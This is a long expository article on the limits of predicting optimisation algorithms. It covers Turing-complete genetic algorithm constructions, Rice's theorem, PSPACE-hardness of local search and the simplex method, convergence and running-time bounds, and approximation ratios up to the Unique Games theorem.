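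The search can avoid the trap by trying tiles with longer top strings first. A left-move tile fits only where the machine moves left, and its top string is longer than the copy tile's. Some clearing tiles create a similar choice, and the longest fitting tile is safe there too. No two available tiles have the same top string, so at most one tile of each length fits, and the search can still draw at random among tiles of equal length. With this rule, the algorithm always finds the right next tile and the theorem holds. The deterministic version also needs the rule, although Loscos and colleagues allow any order there.

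### Which part is the program?

The mutation, fitness function and stopping condition are the same for every machine, and only the tiles differ. In the example, the start tile contains the input 01 and the other fifteen contain the machine, so changing only the digits in the start tile runs the same machine on another input. The start tile therefore serves as the input and the other tiles as the program. The output is the text on the tape in the first halting configuration of the final row.

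This gives the translation that Rice's theorem requires. Har-Peled and Parthasarathy describe an algorithm that writes the tiles from the machine's rules without running the machine. If a procedure could tell from the tiles whether the search returns 7 for input 5, it could be used to decide whether any given Turing machine returns 7 for input 5, which is impossible.

In optimisation terms, however, the whole set of tiles is one instance, and there is only one optimiser. The construction therefore proves that no procedure can decide, for every instance, whether this particular genetic algorithm will ever stop. This is the halting problem again, and the result does not require Rice's theorem.

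### Ants and particles

Loscos and colleagues sketch similar constructions for two other methods. For ant colony optimisation, they use a tree that grows during the search. Each edge stands for a tile, so each path from the root stands for a row. An ant walks from the root to the end of a branch. If the tiles along its path fit, the ant leaves pheromone on the path, and a new edge for each tile grows from the end of the branch. Pheromone never evaporates, and ants choose edges with probabilities proportional to the pheromone on them.

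New edges start without pheromone, so the first ants to reach them need another rule, such as choosing each edge with equal probability. The sketch does not specify one. Once one edge has pheromone and its neighbours have none, all later ants take it. The colony therefore keeps the first tile that fits, and it can get stuck at a left move, as the genetic algorithm can, unless the ants try tiles with longer top strings first.

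For particle swarm optimisation, a particle's position is a row of tiles that can grow. Attraction towards the best particle becomes exact copying, so every particle takes on the best row found so far. The random push then adds one random tile to the end of each row. A particle that adds a fitting tile becomes the new best, and the others copy it. In an ordinary particle swarm, positions have a fixed number of coordinates and particles drift towards better points, so this sketch departs further from the usual method than the genetic algorithm sketch does.

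In both sketches, a list of rejected tiles would again limit how many rounds the search needs for each step of the machine. Loscos and colleagues expect most other popular methods to be Turing-complete too, but they do not prove it, and they say that some methods are not. They leave for later work the question of which restrictions determine whether a method is Turing-complete.

### Evolved programs and evolutionary Turing machines

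Genetic programming is evolutionary search in which each candidate is a program. If those programs can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem applies to what the search returns, so no algorithm can decide, for every evolved program, whether it does what its designers wanted. This limit comes from the programs rather than the search, since it would also hold if someone picked the programs at random. In the tile construction, by contrast, the search itself carries out the computation, and it returns rows of tiles.

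Eberbach introduced an earlier model, the evolutionary Turing machine, in 2005, and developed it with Burgin in *Evolutionary Optimization in an Algorithmic Setting* (2006). It is a sequence of Turing machines, each of which turns one generation of candidates into the next by variation and selection. A universal version can imitate any other evolutionary Turing machine from a description of it. Variation and selection may be any computable operations, so the model is Turing-complete by definition. Loscos and colleagues set out to avoid assuming Turing-completeness in this way.

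Burgin and Eberbach also argue that evolutionary algorithms are more powerful than Turing machines. Their argument depends on accepting as a result whatever a machine has written once the text stops changing, even if the machine never halts or signals that it has finished. By this standard, a machine can solve the halting problem. To decide whether a program M halts on input w, it writes "no", runs M on w, and changes the answer to "yes" if M halts. The answer is eventually correct, but someone who reads "no" cannot tell whether it will still change, so the method gives no usable test of whether M halts.

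### Does this apply to ordinary genetic algorithms?

Once longer tiles come first, the tile-puzzle algorithm finds a match whenever one exists. Whether it will reach its goal therefore depends only on whether the puzzle has a solution, which is undecidable whichever solver one uses. In the travelling salesman problem, by contrast, every instance has a shortest trip, and exhaustive search can find it. Loscos and colleagues conclude that no procedure can decide, in general, whether a genetic algorithm designed for some optimisation problem will produce optimal solutions or reach a given performance ratio. The tile puzzle alone does not establish this for problems like the travelling salesman.

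In a combined search, each individual consists of a round trip and a row of tiles for M and w. The tiles belong to the optimiser's settings, and the list of cities is the instance. Mutation changes only the row until the finish tile is in place, then swaps random pairs of cities in the trip, while the algorithm remembers the shortest trip so far. Random swaps eventually produce every possible trip with probability 1, so the search finds a shortest trip with probability 1 if M halts on w. Otherwise it keeps the cities in the order listed, like the search C in the previous section. No procedure can therefore always tell whether the search will reach a shortest trip on every instance.

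The general conclusion of Loscos and colleagues therefore also holds for the travelling salesman problem, but the proof relies on a route planner that no one would use in practice.

A population of one without crossover may also not count as a genetic algorithm. Loscos and colleagues acknowledge that it resembles simulated annealing and iterated local search, which repeatedly disturbs a solution and improves it again. Their definition of genetic algorithms allows selection and crossover to have no effect, so the theorem is true for the family they define. Adding crossover would not avoid the result. Suppose the population contains several rows that are all correct beginnings of the same computation. If we cut two of them at the same place and join the first part of one to the second part of the other, we get one of the two original rows, so crossover would neither damage nor advance the computation.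 The construction therefore shows what mutation can do when solutions can grow, but not the effect of recombining good solutions, which distinguishes genetic algorithms from simpler methods.

The requirement that solutions can grow matters most in practice, because a machine may use any amount of tape and the row has to hold all of it. Loscos and colleagues reply that growing chromosomes are normal in genetic programming when the designer sets no size limit. They also describe a version that discards old tiles, so that the row grows with the memory the machine uses rather than the number of steps it takes. But some memory must still be able to grow, and a chromosome for a round trip through fifty cities can't, because it has fifty places in every generation.

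Loscos Barroso and colleagues maintain that any restriction strong enough to make genetic algorithms both Turing-incomplete and efficiently predictable would exclude almost all of them. Removing Turing-completeness alone is much easier. Fixing the chromosome length is enough if nothing else in the algorithm's state can grow, and many ordinary genetic algorithms meet that condition. These algorithms may still not be efficiently predictable, since Loscos Barroso and colleagues proved that finding the output of a search with limited memory can be PSPACE-hard.

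## What changes when memory and running time are limited?

A genetic algorithm whose chromosomes have fifty places can run in a fixed amount of memory, and in practice its running time is also limited. Such limits make many otherwise undecidable questions decidable. However, answering them can take as long as the run itself, which may be impractically long, and a claim about all instances can remain undecidable even if every run is short.

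### One instance and a step limit

A user can find out whether a program returns a shortest trip for the cities at 0, 1, −2 and 5 within a million steps by running it for that many steps. The same test works for any finite list of instances whose shortest trips the user knows.

Pérez-Acle (2026) proved in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that a checker that is right about every program must, in the worst case, work about as long as the run would take. Checking the program's text instead of running it therefore cannot always save much computing time. The paper is about a gatekeeper that decides which programs written by an AI assistant may run, and its main example is whether a program performs a forbidden action within T steps. The same argument applies to trips.

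Let D be a checker that takes the text of a program and a limit T, and always answers correctly whether the program returns a shortest trip for the four cities within T steps. Write a program Q that does the following:

1. Run D on Q's own text with the limit T.
2. If D answers "yes", return the trip 0, 1, −2, 5, which has length 16.
3. If D answers "no", return the trip 0, 1, 5, −2, which has length 14.

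Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can obtain its own text, so the first step is possible. If D answered early enough for Q to finish within T steps, D would be wrong whichever answer it gave. Since D is never wrong, it must take so long that Q does not finish within T steps, which makes "no" the correct answer.

More exactly, if D takes t steps on Q, then c · g(t + ℓ) ≥ T − c₀. Here ℓ is the length of D's input in bits, g describes how much slower a program runs inside another one, c is a constant that depends on D, and c₀ accounts for the few steps Q takes after the verdict. On the usual random-access model of a computer, g is linear, so t is at least a fixed fraction of T for large T. Q stays short as T grows, because only one number in its text changes. For example, a limit of a trillion steps takes forty bits to write down, but D must run for at least a fixed fraction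 of a trillion steps.

Pérez-Acle also tested this with eight gatekeepers, each facing a program written to defeat it, at limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran the program for the full limit was right every time, and the other seven were wrong every time. Of those seven, one ran the program for half the limit, another searched the program's text for the forbidden instruction, and another tossed a coin.

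The bound applies only to checkers that must always answer and always be right. A checker that may return "unknown" can be fast, and even a crude one may do well on programs that weren't designed to defeat it. For example, Pérez-Acle found that short test runs usually give the right answer on random programs.

Someone who has done the long run may not be able to give others a short proof of the result. Pérez-Acle points out that if every program that performs the forbidden action within T steps had a short, quickly checkable certificate of this, every problem solvable in exponential time would be in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Whether that is so is an open question.

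### Limited memory

A program with m bits of memory, including its current place in the code, has at most 2ᵐ configurations. If it is deterministic and has not stopped after 2ᵐ steps, it has repeated a configuration and will run forever. Halting is therefore decidable for such programs. This also holds for programs that make random choices using a pseudorandom generator, as is usual in software, because the generator's state is part of the memory.

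The number of configurations doubles with each added bit of memory. A hundred bits allow about 1.3 × 10³⁰ configurations, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need 4 × 10¹³ years to go through them all. A population of a hundred trips through fifty cities, at six bits per city, takes up 30,000 bits.

The argument with Q also rules out a general shortcut here. According to Pérez-Acle, a checker that always correctly decides whether a program with m bits of memory will ever perform the forbidden action needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps for some program whose length is only proportional to m. The checker also needs more than m − c bits of memory, where c is a constant that depends on the checker. With less, a program could run the checker on itself within its own m bits and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

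These results concern programs in general, but Loscos Barroso and colleagues proved a similar result for local search. They started from linear bounded automata, which are Turing machines whose tape is limited in proportion to the length of their input. *PSPACE-Completeness of Majority Automata Networks* (2015) explains that deciding whether such a machine accepts a given input is PSPACE-complete. This means that the problem can be solved in polynomial memory and is at least as hard as every other problem that can be. It is this hard because padding the input with enough blanks turns any polynomial-memory computation into a linear-memory one.

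Loscos Barroso and colleagues translate the automaton and its input into a tile puzzle, much as in the construction for Turing machines, so that the finished row lists the automaton's configurations. The row can become exponentially long, but a search that discards old tiles only has to keep the unmatched part of the bottom string. This part is about as long as one configuration, which always fits on the automaton's tape. The search can therefore follow the whole computation in linear memory and return the automaton's answer.

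Predicting the output of a deterministic search with linear memory is therefore PSPACE-hard. A polynomial-time method of prediction would solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time, including, as *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* (2018) notes, deciding who wins a version of chess generalised to boards of any size. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. Loscos Barroso and colleagues also apply their criteria to depth-first search, which follows one line of choices until it fails and then backs up, so the difficulty does not depend on chance or evolution.

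The same paper adapts Rice's theorem to linear memory by showing that deciding any non-trivial semantic property of searches of this kind is PSPACE-hard. As in the usual proof, a program T first runs a machine M, here a linear bounded automaton, on an input w. If M accepts w, T then behaves like K, a linear-memory program that has the property. Otherwise, T runs for ever. The memory needed for M and w doesn't depend on the length of T's own input, so T still uses linear memory. A fast test for the property would therefore quickly decide whether M accepts w, which is a PSPACE-complete problem.

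PSPACE-hardness concerns the worst cases as inputs grow, so it does not imply that a particular genetic algorithm with a hundred chromosomes is hard to predict. Nobody uses local search to lay tiles that encode an automaton, but similar results exist for methods that people use.

### Which local optimum will the search reach?

The oldest local search method for the travelling salesman problem is 2-opt, which Croes studied in 1958. It removes two links from a trip and reconnects the pieces the other way if that makes the trip shorter. For example, the nearest neighbour trip 0, 1, −2, 5 has length 16. Replacing the links from 1 to −2 and from 5 back to 0 (total length 8) with links from 1 to 5 and from −2 to 0 (total length 6) shortens it to 14. The search stops at a local optimum, a trip that no single exchange can shorten. A more general method, k-opt, exchanges up to k links at a time.

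Researchers have known since the 1970s that some sequences of 2-opt improvements take exponentially many steps. In *Closing All-Exp Gaps in Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem*, Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy (2026) proved that for some starting trips, no pivot rule (a rule for choosing among the available improvements) can avoid such a sequence. They arrange the cities in layers so that the search must go through each layer at least twice for every pass through the next. With forty layers, a single pass through the last requires at least 2³⁹ passes through the first, or about 550 billion.

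A long run can be easy to predict. A counter that goes from 000…0 to 111…1 takes exponentially many steps, but we know in advance where it ends. In the construction of Heimann and colleagues, all runs make the same moves and differ only in the order of a few independent ones, so they all end at the same trip.

*A Parameterized-Complexity Framework for Finding Local Optima* (Ganian, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes what they call the standard algorithm problem, which is to predict the local optimum at which a search will stop, given an instance, a starting solution and a fixed pivot rule. David Johnson, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced the problem in 1988, and they, Alejandro Schäffer and others proved that several versions are PSPACE-complete. According to *Worst Case and Probabilistic Analysis of the 2-Opt Algorithm for the TSP* (2023), Fischer and Torenvliet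 showed that, for 2-opt, it is PSPACE-hard to compute a local optimum that the search can reach from a given starting trip.

Fischer and Torenvliet's result is about arbitrary distances, but it extends to distances that satisfy the triangle inequality. As Heimann and colleagues note, we can enforce the triangle inequality by adding the same large number to every distance. This leaves the gain from every exchange unchanged, so the search makes the same moves as before.

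The same trick shows that a user can have a guarantee without being able to predict the result. If the largest distance is W and we add W to every distance, they all lie between W and 2W, so the trip 2-opt returns is at most twice as long as the shortest one. If we add 100W instead, it is at most 1.01 times as long. Predicting which trip 2-opt will return is still PSPACE-hard.

For large k, probably no polynomial-time method can find a local optimum of k-opt, even if any local optimum will do and the method can avoid the long search. Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy (2026), in *On the PLS-Completeness of k-Opt Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem*, proved that if k is at least 15, such a method would yield a polynomial-time method for every problem in the class PLS. This class contains the local search problems in which a computer can quickly find an improvement or confirm that there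 is none. A 1989 proof by Krentel needed a k of more than a thousand and had a substantial gap. The new proof doesn't settle how hard prediction is for these k, because it starts from a problem not known to have the stronger kind of completeness that would carry PSPACE-completeness over to k-opt.

| Question about k-opt | What is known | Values of k |
|---|---|---|
| How many improvements can a run need? | Exponentially many from some starting trips, under every pivot rule | 2 and above |
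| How hard is it to find any local optimum, by any method? | As hard as every problem in PLS | 15 and above |
| How hard is it to compute a local optimum that the search can reach from a given trip? | PSPACE-hard | 2 |

Predictions are easy when the distances are small whole numbers. If no distance exceeds W, a trip through n cities has length at most nW. Each improvement shortens it by at least 1, so the search stops after at most nW improvements. With 1,000 cities and distances of up to 5,000 kilometres, rounded to whole kilometres, the search makes at most five million improvements, which a computer can carry out. The hard instances therefore need distances with many digits. Similarly, Ganian and colleagues proved that local search is efficient if only a few different weights occur, for a broad family of problems whose solutions are sets of vertices or edges in a network.

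### The simplex method

Linear programming means finding the best value of a linear function under linear constraints, for example by finding the cheapest mixture of foods that meets nutritional requirements. The allowed solutions form a region with flat sides and corners. George Dantzig's simplex method moves from one corner to a neighbouring one, never making the value worse, until no neighbour is better. This is local search, but in linear programming a local optimum is always a best solution overall. The method therefore always finds a best solution if one exists, provided it has a rule to stop it from cycling forever.

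Even so, the simplex method's output can be hard to predict. Dantzig's pivot rule picks the variable whose change improves the objective fastest per unit. Fearnley and Savani, in *The Complexity of the Simplex Method*, proved that it is PSPACE-complete to find the solution the method computes with this rule, or to decide whether the rule will ever choose a particular variable.

Predicting which solution the simplex method returns can be hard only when a linear program has several optimal solutions. If there is only one, other methods can find it in polynomial time, and the simplex method will return the same one. A user who only wants the optimal value does not need this prediction.

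Predictability also depends on the pivot rule. *On Simplex Pivoting Rules and Complexity Theory* (2014) proves that, for some rules, deciding whether the simplex method will pass through a given basis, the set of variables that describes a corner, is PSPACE-complete. For Dantzig's shadow vertex algorithm, the same question can be answered in polynomial time. Outside linear programming, *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* cites a 2016 PSPACE-completeness result by Roughgarden and Wang for Lloyd's k-means algorithm, a standard way to cluster data.

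### Short runs on infinitely many instances

A guarantee covers every instance in a class, and limiting each run does not make the class finite. The example of the optimiser B, which tried every trip, already showed that always-optimal behaviour is undecidable even for programs that always stop. B was very slow, but a strict limit on running time does not remove the problem, as a fast optimiser built on a well-known method shows.

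The double-tree method works on distances that satisfy the triangle inequality. It finds the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the cities, walks around this tree using each link twice, and skips cities it has already visited. Removing one link from a shortest trip leaves a path that connects all the cities, so the tree is no longer than the shortest trip. The walk is twice as long as the tree, and skipping cities does not lengthen it, so the resulting trip is at most twice as long as the shortest one.

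Now let E be an optimiser that takes a list of n cities and does the following:

1. Run M on w for n steps.
2. If M has not halted, return the double-tree trip.
3. If M has halted, return the cities in the order listed.

E runs in time polynomial in n. If M never halts, E always returns the double-tree trip, so its ratio never exceeds 2.

Suppose instead that M halts at step 1,000, and that E is given 1,000 cities in two clusters of 500, listed so that the clusters alternate. Cities in the same cluster are one millimetre apart, and cities in different clusters are one kilometre apart. Because M halts by step 1,000, E returns the listed order, which crosses between the clusters at every step and is 1,000 kilometres long. The shortest trip crosses only twice and has 998 links of one millimetre, so it is just under 2.001 kilometres long, and the ratio is about 499.75. However, E returns a double-tree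 trip on every list of up to 999 cities, so the ratio will be at most 2 in all tests of that size.

The same thing happens whenever M halts. If the number of cities n is even and the list alternates between two clusters, the ratio is close to n/2, which is above 2 once n is at least 6. So E's ratio is at most 2 on every instance if and only if M never halts on w, and no procedure can decide this for all M and w. Limiting memory does not help either, because M can reach at most n new tape cells in n steps.

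Banning open-ended loops from the programming language would not change this. Programs whose loops all have a number of repetitions fixed in advance always halt, and they compute the primitive recursive functions. E can be such a program. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (2016) notes that Rice's theorem as stated is false for these programs, but also proves that it is undecidable whether such a program ever gives the same output for two different inputs. Whether every number occurs among its outputs is a harder question, one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015) determines exactly which properties are decidable or confirmable for this class and others like it, including the functions computable in polynomial time.

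### Limiting the instances as well

The claim about E becomes decidable if we also limit the size of the instances. Fifty cities have 1,225 distances between them, so if each distance is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, there are 10³⁶⁷⁵ possible instances. That number is finite, but no one could test that many.

When the input size is fixed, a program with a step limit is equivalent to a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that turns input bits into output bits. Borchert and Stephan looked for a counterpart of Rice's theorem for circuits with one output bit. They studied properties that depend only on how many inputs make the circuit output 1, such as "none" or "an odd number". All these properties are decidable, since one can try every input, but Borchert and Stephan proved that every non-trivial one is hard for UP, the class of NP problems in which each yes-instance has exactly one solution.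 *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* strengthens this to problems with at most some constant number of solutions. These lower bounds are weak compared with Rice's theorem, and they rule out a fast method only if the problems in these classes are hard.

For an optimiser and a fixed instance size, we can build a circuit that reads an instance and a rival trip, and outputs 1 if the optimiser's trip is more than twice as long as the rival. The optimiser's trip is at most twice as long as the shortest one on all instances of that size exactly when no input makes the circuit output 1. For circuits in general, deciding whether no input gives 1 is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is false for all truth values of its variables.

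Circuits that come from optimisers are no easier. Suppose the optimiser E contains a logical formula in place of M, and reads the last digits of the distances as truth values, 0 for false and 1 for true. It returns the listed order if these values make the formula true, and the double-tree trip otherwise. If some truth values make the formula true, an instance can carry them in its last digits and give a ratio far above 2. One such instance has two clusters listed alternately, with distances of 10 or 11 within them and 1,000,000 or 1,000,001 between them. If no truth values make the formula true, the optimiser always returns the double-tree trip, so the ratio never exceeds 2. Someone who has a bad instance can prove the failure quickly by showing a trip less than half as long, but finding the instance means finding values that make the formula true.

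## What can still be proved about particular optimisers and problems?

Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about a single optimiser, because such a proof can use facts about how that optimiser works, as the proof for the double-tree method did. Loscos and colleagues point out that proofs are also possible for families of methods too restricted to be Turing-complete.

People look for proofs about one optimiser or one family of optimisers at a time, and sometimes find none. How much users can learn from these proofs ranges from a great deal to almost nothing.

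### Convergence

The reasoning about blind guessing also applies to any search that stores its best solution and, whatever has happened so far, has a chance of at least p > 0 of producing an optimal solution at the next step. The chance that it has not found an optimal solution after t steps is at most (1 − p)ᵗ, which tends to zero as t grows. Many convergence theorems for evolutionary algorithms rest on this argument.

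The simplest such algorithm, the (1+1) EA, has a single parent, a string of n bits. At each step it copies the parent, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n (the mutation rate), and replaces the parent with the copy if the copy is at least as good. Suppose n is 20 and there is only one optimum. In the worst case, the parent differs from the optimum in every place, so all 20 bits must flip at once, each with probability 1/20. Thus p can be as small as 20⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶, and t must then be about 5 × 10²⁶ for the bound (1 − p)ᵗ to fall below one per cent. Exhaustive search would finish after about a million trials, because there are only 2²⁰ strings of 20 bits.

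Loscos Barroso and colleagues criticised most convergence proofs for treating the method as an exhaustive search. In this example the criticism is too mild, because the proof gives a far longer time than exhaustive search takes. The algorithm really is that slow on some problems, such as one where the score is the number of ones, except that twenty zeros score 21. The search almost always climbs to twenty ones, and then only a flip of all twenty bits can improve the score. That flip takes 10²⁶ steps on average, or about three billion years at a billion steps a second. But if twenty zeros score nothing, the same algorithm finds the optimum in fewer than 200 steps on average. The convergence proof gives the same bound for both problems because it uses only p. The criticism is therefore right about the proof, but it is little guide to the algorithm's speed on a given problem.

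Current work follows the same pattern. *A Finite Markov Chain Analysis of the Simplified Swarm Optimisation Update Rule* (2026) bounds the time a swarm method needs to reach the optimum by the time pure random search needs, then analyses two simple test functions separately.

Convergence theorems for simulated annealing need a different argument, because they concern the current solution, which can get worse. At temperature T, the method accepts a change that raises the cost by d with probability e^(−d/T). Suppose the search is in a local optimum and must climb by d to leave it, and the temperature at step t is c/ln t for some constant c. The chance of making the climb at step t is then roughly t^(−d/c). If d is at most c, these chances sum to infinity over all steps, so the search will keep escaping. If d is greater than c, the sum is finite and the search may stay in the local optimum for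 ever. Bruce Hajek made this argument exact in 1988, proving that under mild conditions the probability that the current solution is optimal tends to 1 if and only if c is at least the depth of the deepest local optimum that is not a global one.

Cooling this slowly takes a long time. If the deepest trap has depth 10 and c is 10, the temperature reaches 1 after about 22,000 steps, 0.5 after 485 million, and 0.25 after 2.4 × 10¹⁷. In practice, people cool much faster and lose the guarantee. Loscos and colleagues remark that sufficiently slow cooling can take exponential time, which in practice is as long as exhaustive search.

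*On the Run-time Behaviour of Stochastic Local Search Algorithms for SAT* (Hoos, 1999) showed that convergence can still matter to users of programs that look for truth values satisfying a logical formula. The formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of a few variables to have a stated value. Hoos called convergence "probabilistic asymptotic completeness" and proved that occasional random-walk steps ensure it. A random-walk step picks a false clause and flips one of its variables at random. Every solution makes this clause true, so it differs from the current values on at least one of the clause's variables. With k clauses of at most l variables each, the step therefore moves closer to a given solution with probability at least 1/(kl). If each search step is a random-walk step with probability q, the search walks straight to a solution of an n-variable formula with probability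 at least (q/(kl))ⁿ.

This is useless as a bound on time. For 100 variables, 430 clauses of three variables and q = 0.01, the probability is about 10⁻⁵¹¹, while a blind guess at all the truth values succeeds with probability at least 10⁻³¹. But the property matters in practice, because the search methods that lacked it got stuck. Novelty, one of the best at the time, picks a false clause and flips either the best or the second-best variable in it. Hoos found a formula with five variables on which Novelty can cycle forever, because the variable that has to change always ranks third. A related method, R-Novelty, solved a large planning problem in only 28 of 1,000 runs of 100 million steps each. When Hoos replaced one step in a hundred with a random-walk step, all 1,000 runs succeeded, after about 8 million steps on average.

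### Running time

To bound the time, a proof has to use the problem as well as the algorithm. Take the (1+1) EA again, with the number of ones as the score, and suppose that i zeros remain. A step certainly improves the score if it flips exactly one of these zeros and leaves the other n − 1 bits alone. The probability of this is i · (1/n) · (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, which is at least i/(en) because (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹ is never below 1/e. The expected wait for an improvement is therefore at most en/i. The number of zeros never rises, so the search has to wait at most once for each i from n down to 1. Adding up the waits gives

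en/n + en/(n − 1) + … + en/1 = e n Hₙ, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

For n = 100, the bound is about 1,410 steps, although there are 1.3 × 10³⁰ strings. For n = 20, it is 196. The same bound holds if the score is the number of places that agree with a hidden string, whatever that string is, because the algorithm treats ones and zeros alike. For n = 100, it therefore covers 2¹⁰⁰ instances. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a run takes more than ten times the expected time is at most one in ten.

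Researchers extend this reasoning to other problems by choosing a potential, a number that measures how far the search is from its goal, and bounding how much it falls per step. In *Agentic Algorithm Design*, Lehre (2026) had AI agents do this work. The agents propose a search algorithm, choose a potential between 0 and 1, and write a proof in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The system never compares algorithms by running them. If the potential falls by at least ε with probability at least p at every step, and rises rarely enough, the expected time is at most 4/(εp).

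One of Lehre's test problems, CycleUncover, was new. An even number n of vertices form a cycle in a hidden order, and the task is to select every second one. The algorithm can only submit selections and read their scores. A selection without neighbours scores n plus the number of selected vertices; any other selection scores only the number of selected vertices. This leads the (1+1) EA to select everything, and it can then improve only by dropping at least half the vertices at once. Lehre proved that the (1+1) EA's expected time is exponential. The agent's algorithm instead submits pairs of vertices. A pair scores 2 if the two are neighbours and n + 2 if they are not, so the algorithm can follow the cycle from neighbour to neighbour, marking vertices alternately. Finding each next neighbour by random trials takes on the order of n submissions, so the whole cycle takes on the order of n².

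Strong models completed such a proof in 12 of 15 runs. The proved bounds can be loose. When the objective was the number of ones, the agent proved a bound of order n³ for a variant of the (1+1) EA that actually takes time of order n log n. On another test function, the agent's bound fell from order n³ to order n² after Lehre supplied one inequality, although the mutation rule stayed the same.

Local search for logical formulas has guarantees of this kind too. The basic version of WalkSAT repeatedly picks a false clause and flips a random variable in it. In 1991 Christos Papadimitriou analysed formulas with two variables per clause. If such a formula has a solution, at least one of the two variables in any false clause disagrees with it, so each flip brings the search closer to that solution with probability at least 1/2. For a formula with n variables, the number of disagreements then behaves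 no worse than a fair random walk between 0 and n, which reaches 0 after at most n² steps on average. A satisfiable formula of this kind with 1,000 variables therefore needs at most a million flips on average.

Most formulas are much easier than that. A random 2-SAT formula with n variables and αn clauses almost certainly has a solution if α is below 1, and almost certainly has none if α is above 1. *WalkSAT is linear on random 2-SAT* (Berenbrink, Coja-Oghlan and colleagues, 2024) proves that for every α below 1, the expected number of flips is at most Cn/(1 − α)², for some constant C. This expected number is an average over WalkSAT's own random choices. The bound holds for a random formula with a probability that tends to 1 as n grows, so a few formulas may take longer.

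The proof uses chains of forced values. If a clause requires "not x, or y", making x true forces y to be true, which may force further variables. Once WalkSAT has given every variable in such a chain its forced value, it never flips any of them again. The sum of the squares of the chain lengths limits the number of flips, and in random formulas with α below 1, the chains are so short that this sum grows only in proportion to n.

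With three variables per clause, a flip can have a 2/3 probability of moving away from the solution, and the best general bounds are exponential. Uwe Schöning proved that WalkSAT with restarts needs about (4/3)ⁿ steps on satisfiable formulas with n variables. For 100 variables, that is about 3 × 10¹² steps, compared with 10³⁰ possible assignments, so the criticism that such guarantees are no better than exhaustive search does not apply to this theorem.

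Berenbrink and colleagues also review results for random formulas with k variables per clause, where k is large. WalkSAT takes linear time up to a constant times 2ᵏ/k clauses per variable, and exponential time from about 2ᵏ(log k)²/k, even though solutions exist up to about 2ᵏ ln 2. Whether a program is provably fast or provably slow can therefore depend on the class of instances.

### Ratios

Proving a bound on the ratio requires comparing the result with an optimum nobody has computed. The standard example is choosing k items to maximise a value that is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns: an item adds no more to a larger collection than to a smaller one contained in it. The empty collection must also be worth nothing, and adding an item must never lower the value. At each step, the greedy method adds the item that raises the value most.

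Suppose the greedy collection falls short of the optimum by g. Adding all k items of an optimal collection would add at least g. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of them would add g/k or more by itself, so the next greedy choice also adds at least g/k. Each choice therefore multiplies the shortfall by at most 1 − 1/k. After k choices, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the optimal value is missing, which is less than 1/e. So the greedy method always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or 63.2 per cent, of the best value, as George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978.

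With two choices the bound is 75 per cent, and the greedy method sometimes achieves only that. For example, a town with eight districts might be able to open clinics at two of three sites. Site A serves districts 1 to 4, B serves 5 to 8, and C serves 3 to 6. Each site serves four districts, so the greedy method may choose C first. Either of the others then adds only two districts, for a total of six, whereas A and B together would serve all eight.

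An evolutionary algorithm can match this guarantee. It starts with the empty collection and keeps the best collection found so far of each size up to k. At each step it copies one of these at random and goes through all n items, adding each item if absent or removing it if present, with probability 1/n. It picks the collection needed for the next greedy improvement with probability at least 1/(k + 1), and it adds the greedy item and changes nothing else with probability at least 1/(en). So on average it completes the k greedy improvements within e n k(k + 1) steps, which is about 30,000 for choosing 10 items out of 100. Tobias Friedrich and Frank Neumann proved results of this kind in 2014.

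No fast method can do much better in general. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing any larger constant fraction is NP-hard, even when the value is the number of districts served.

### The Unique Games theorem

For many other problems, the best possible ratio depended on a conjecture that Subhash Khot stated in 2002. It concerns puzzles called unique games, in which each variable takes one of finitely many values and each constraint links two variables so that the value of either determines the value of the other.

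If all the constraints can hold at once, the puzzle is easy to solve by choosing a value for one variable and following the links, then trying the next value if this leads to a contradiction. Butti and Dalmau proved in *Stochastic Local Search Algorithms for Constraint Satisfaction* that a local search method much like WalkSAT also solves these puzzles, and a somewhat wider class, in time proportional to n² times the number of values. With 100 variables and three values, a run of about 163,000 steps finds a solution with probability at least 1/2. The probability that twenty independent runs all fail is below one in a million.

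The Unique Games Conjecture is that the puzzle becomes hard once a few constraints may fail. For any small ε and δ, if each variable can take enough values, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints can hold from puzzles where at most a fraction δ can. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a proof by one of its models. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the proof converts any logical formula with three variables per clause into such a puzzle in polynomial time. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) reports that a computer-checked version in Lean runs to 475 files.

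The theorem matters for optimisation because of what it implies about semidefinite relaxation, a technique that replaces yes-or-no choices with vectors, solves the easier problem efficiently, and then rounds the vectors back to choices. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that for many problems, doing even slightly better than this technique is now known to be NP-hard. Prasad Raghavendra proved a general form in 2008, assuming the conjecture. It covers problems where the goal is to satisfy as many constraints as possible. Unless P = NP, the best ratio an efficient algorithm can guarantee for each of these problems equals the smallest possible ratio between the true optimum and the value of a standard relaxation.

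Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT*, applied Raghavendra's result to the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. They constructed formulas for which the relaxation overestimates the optimum by a factor slightly greater than 8/7. This rules out a polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees even 0.8734 of the optimum on clauses of all lengths. It had been natural to hope for a guarantee of 7/8, because a random assignment satisfies a clause of three variables with probability 7/8 and longer clauses with a higher probability.

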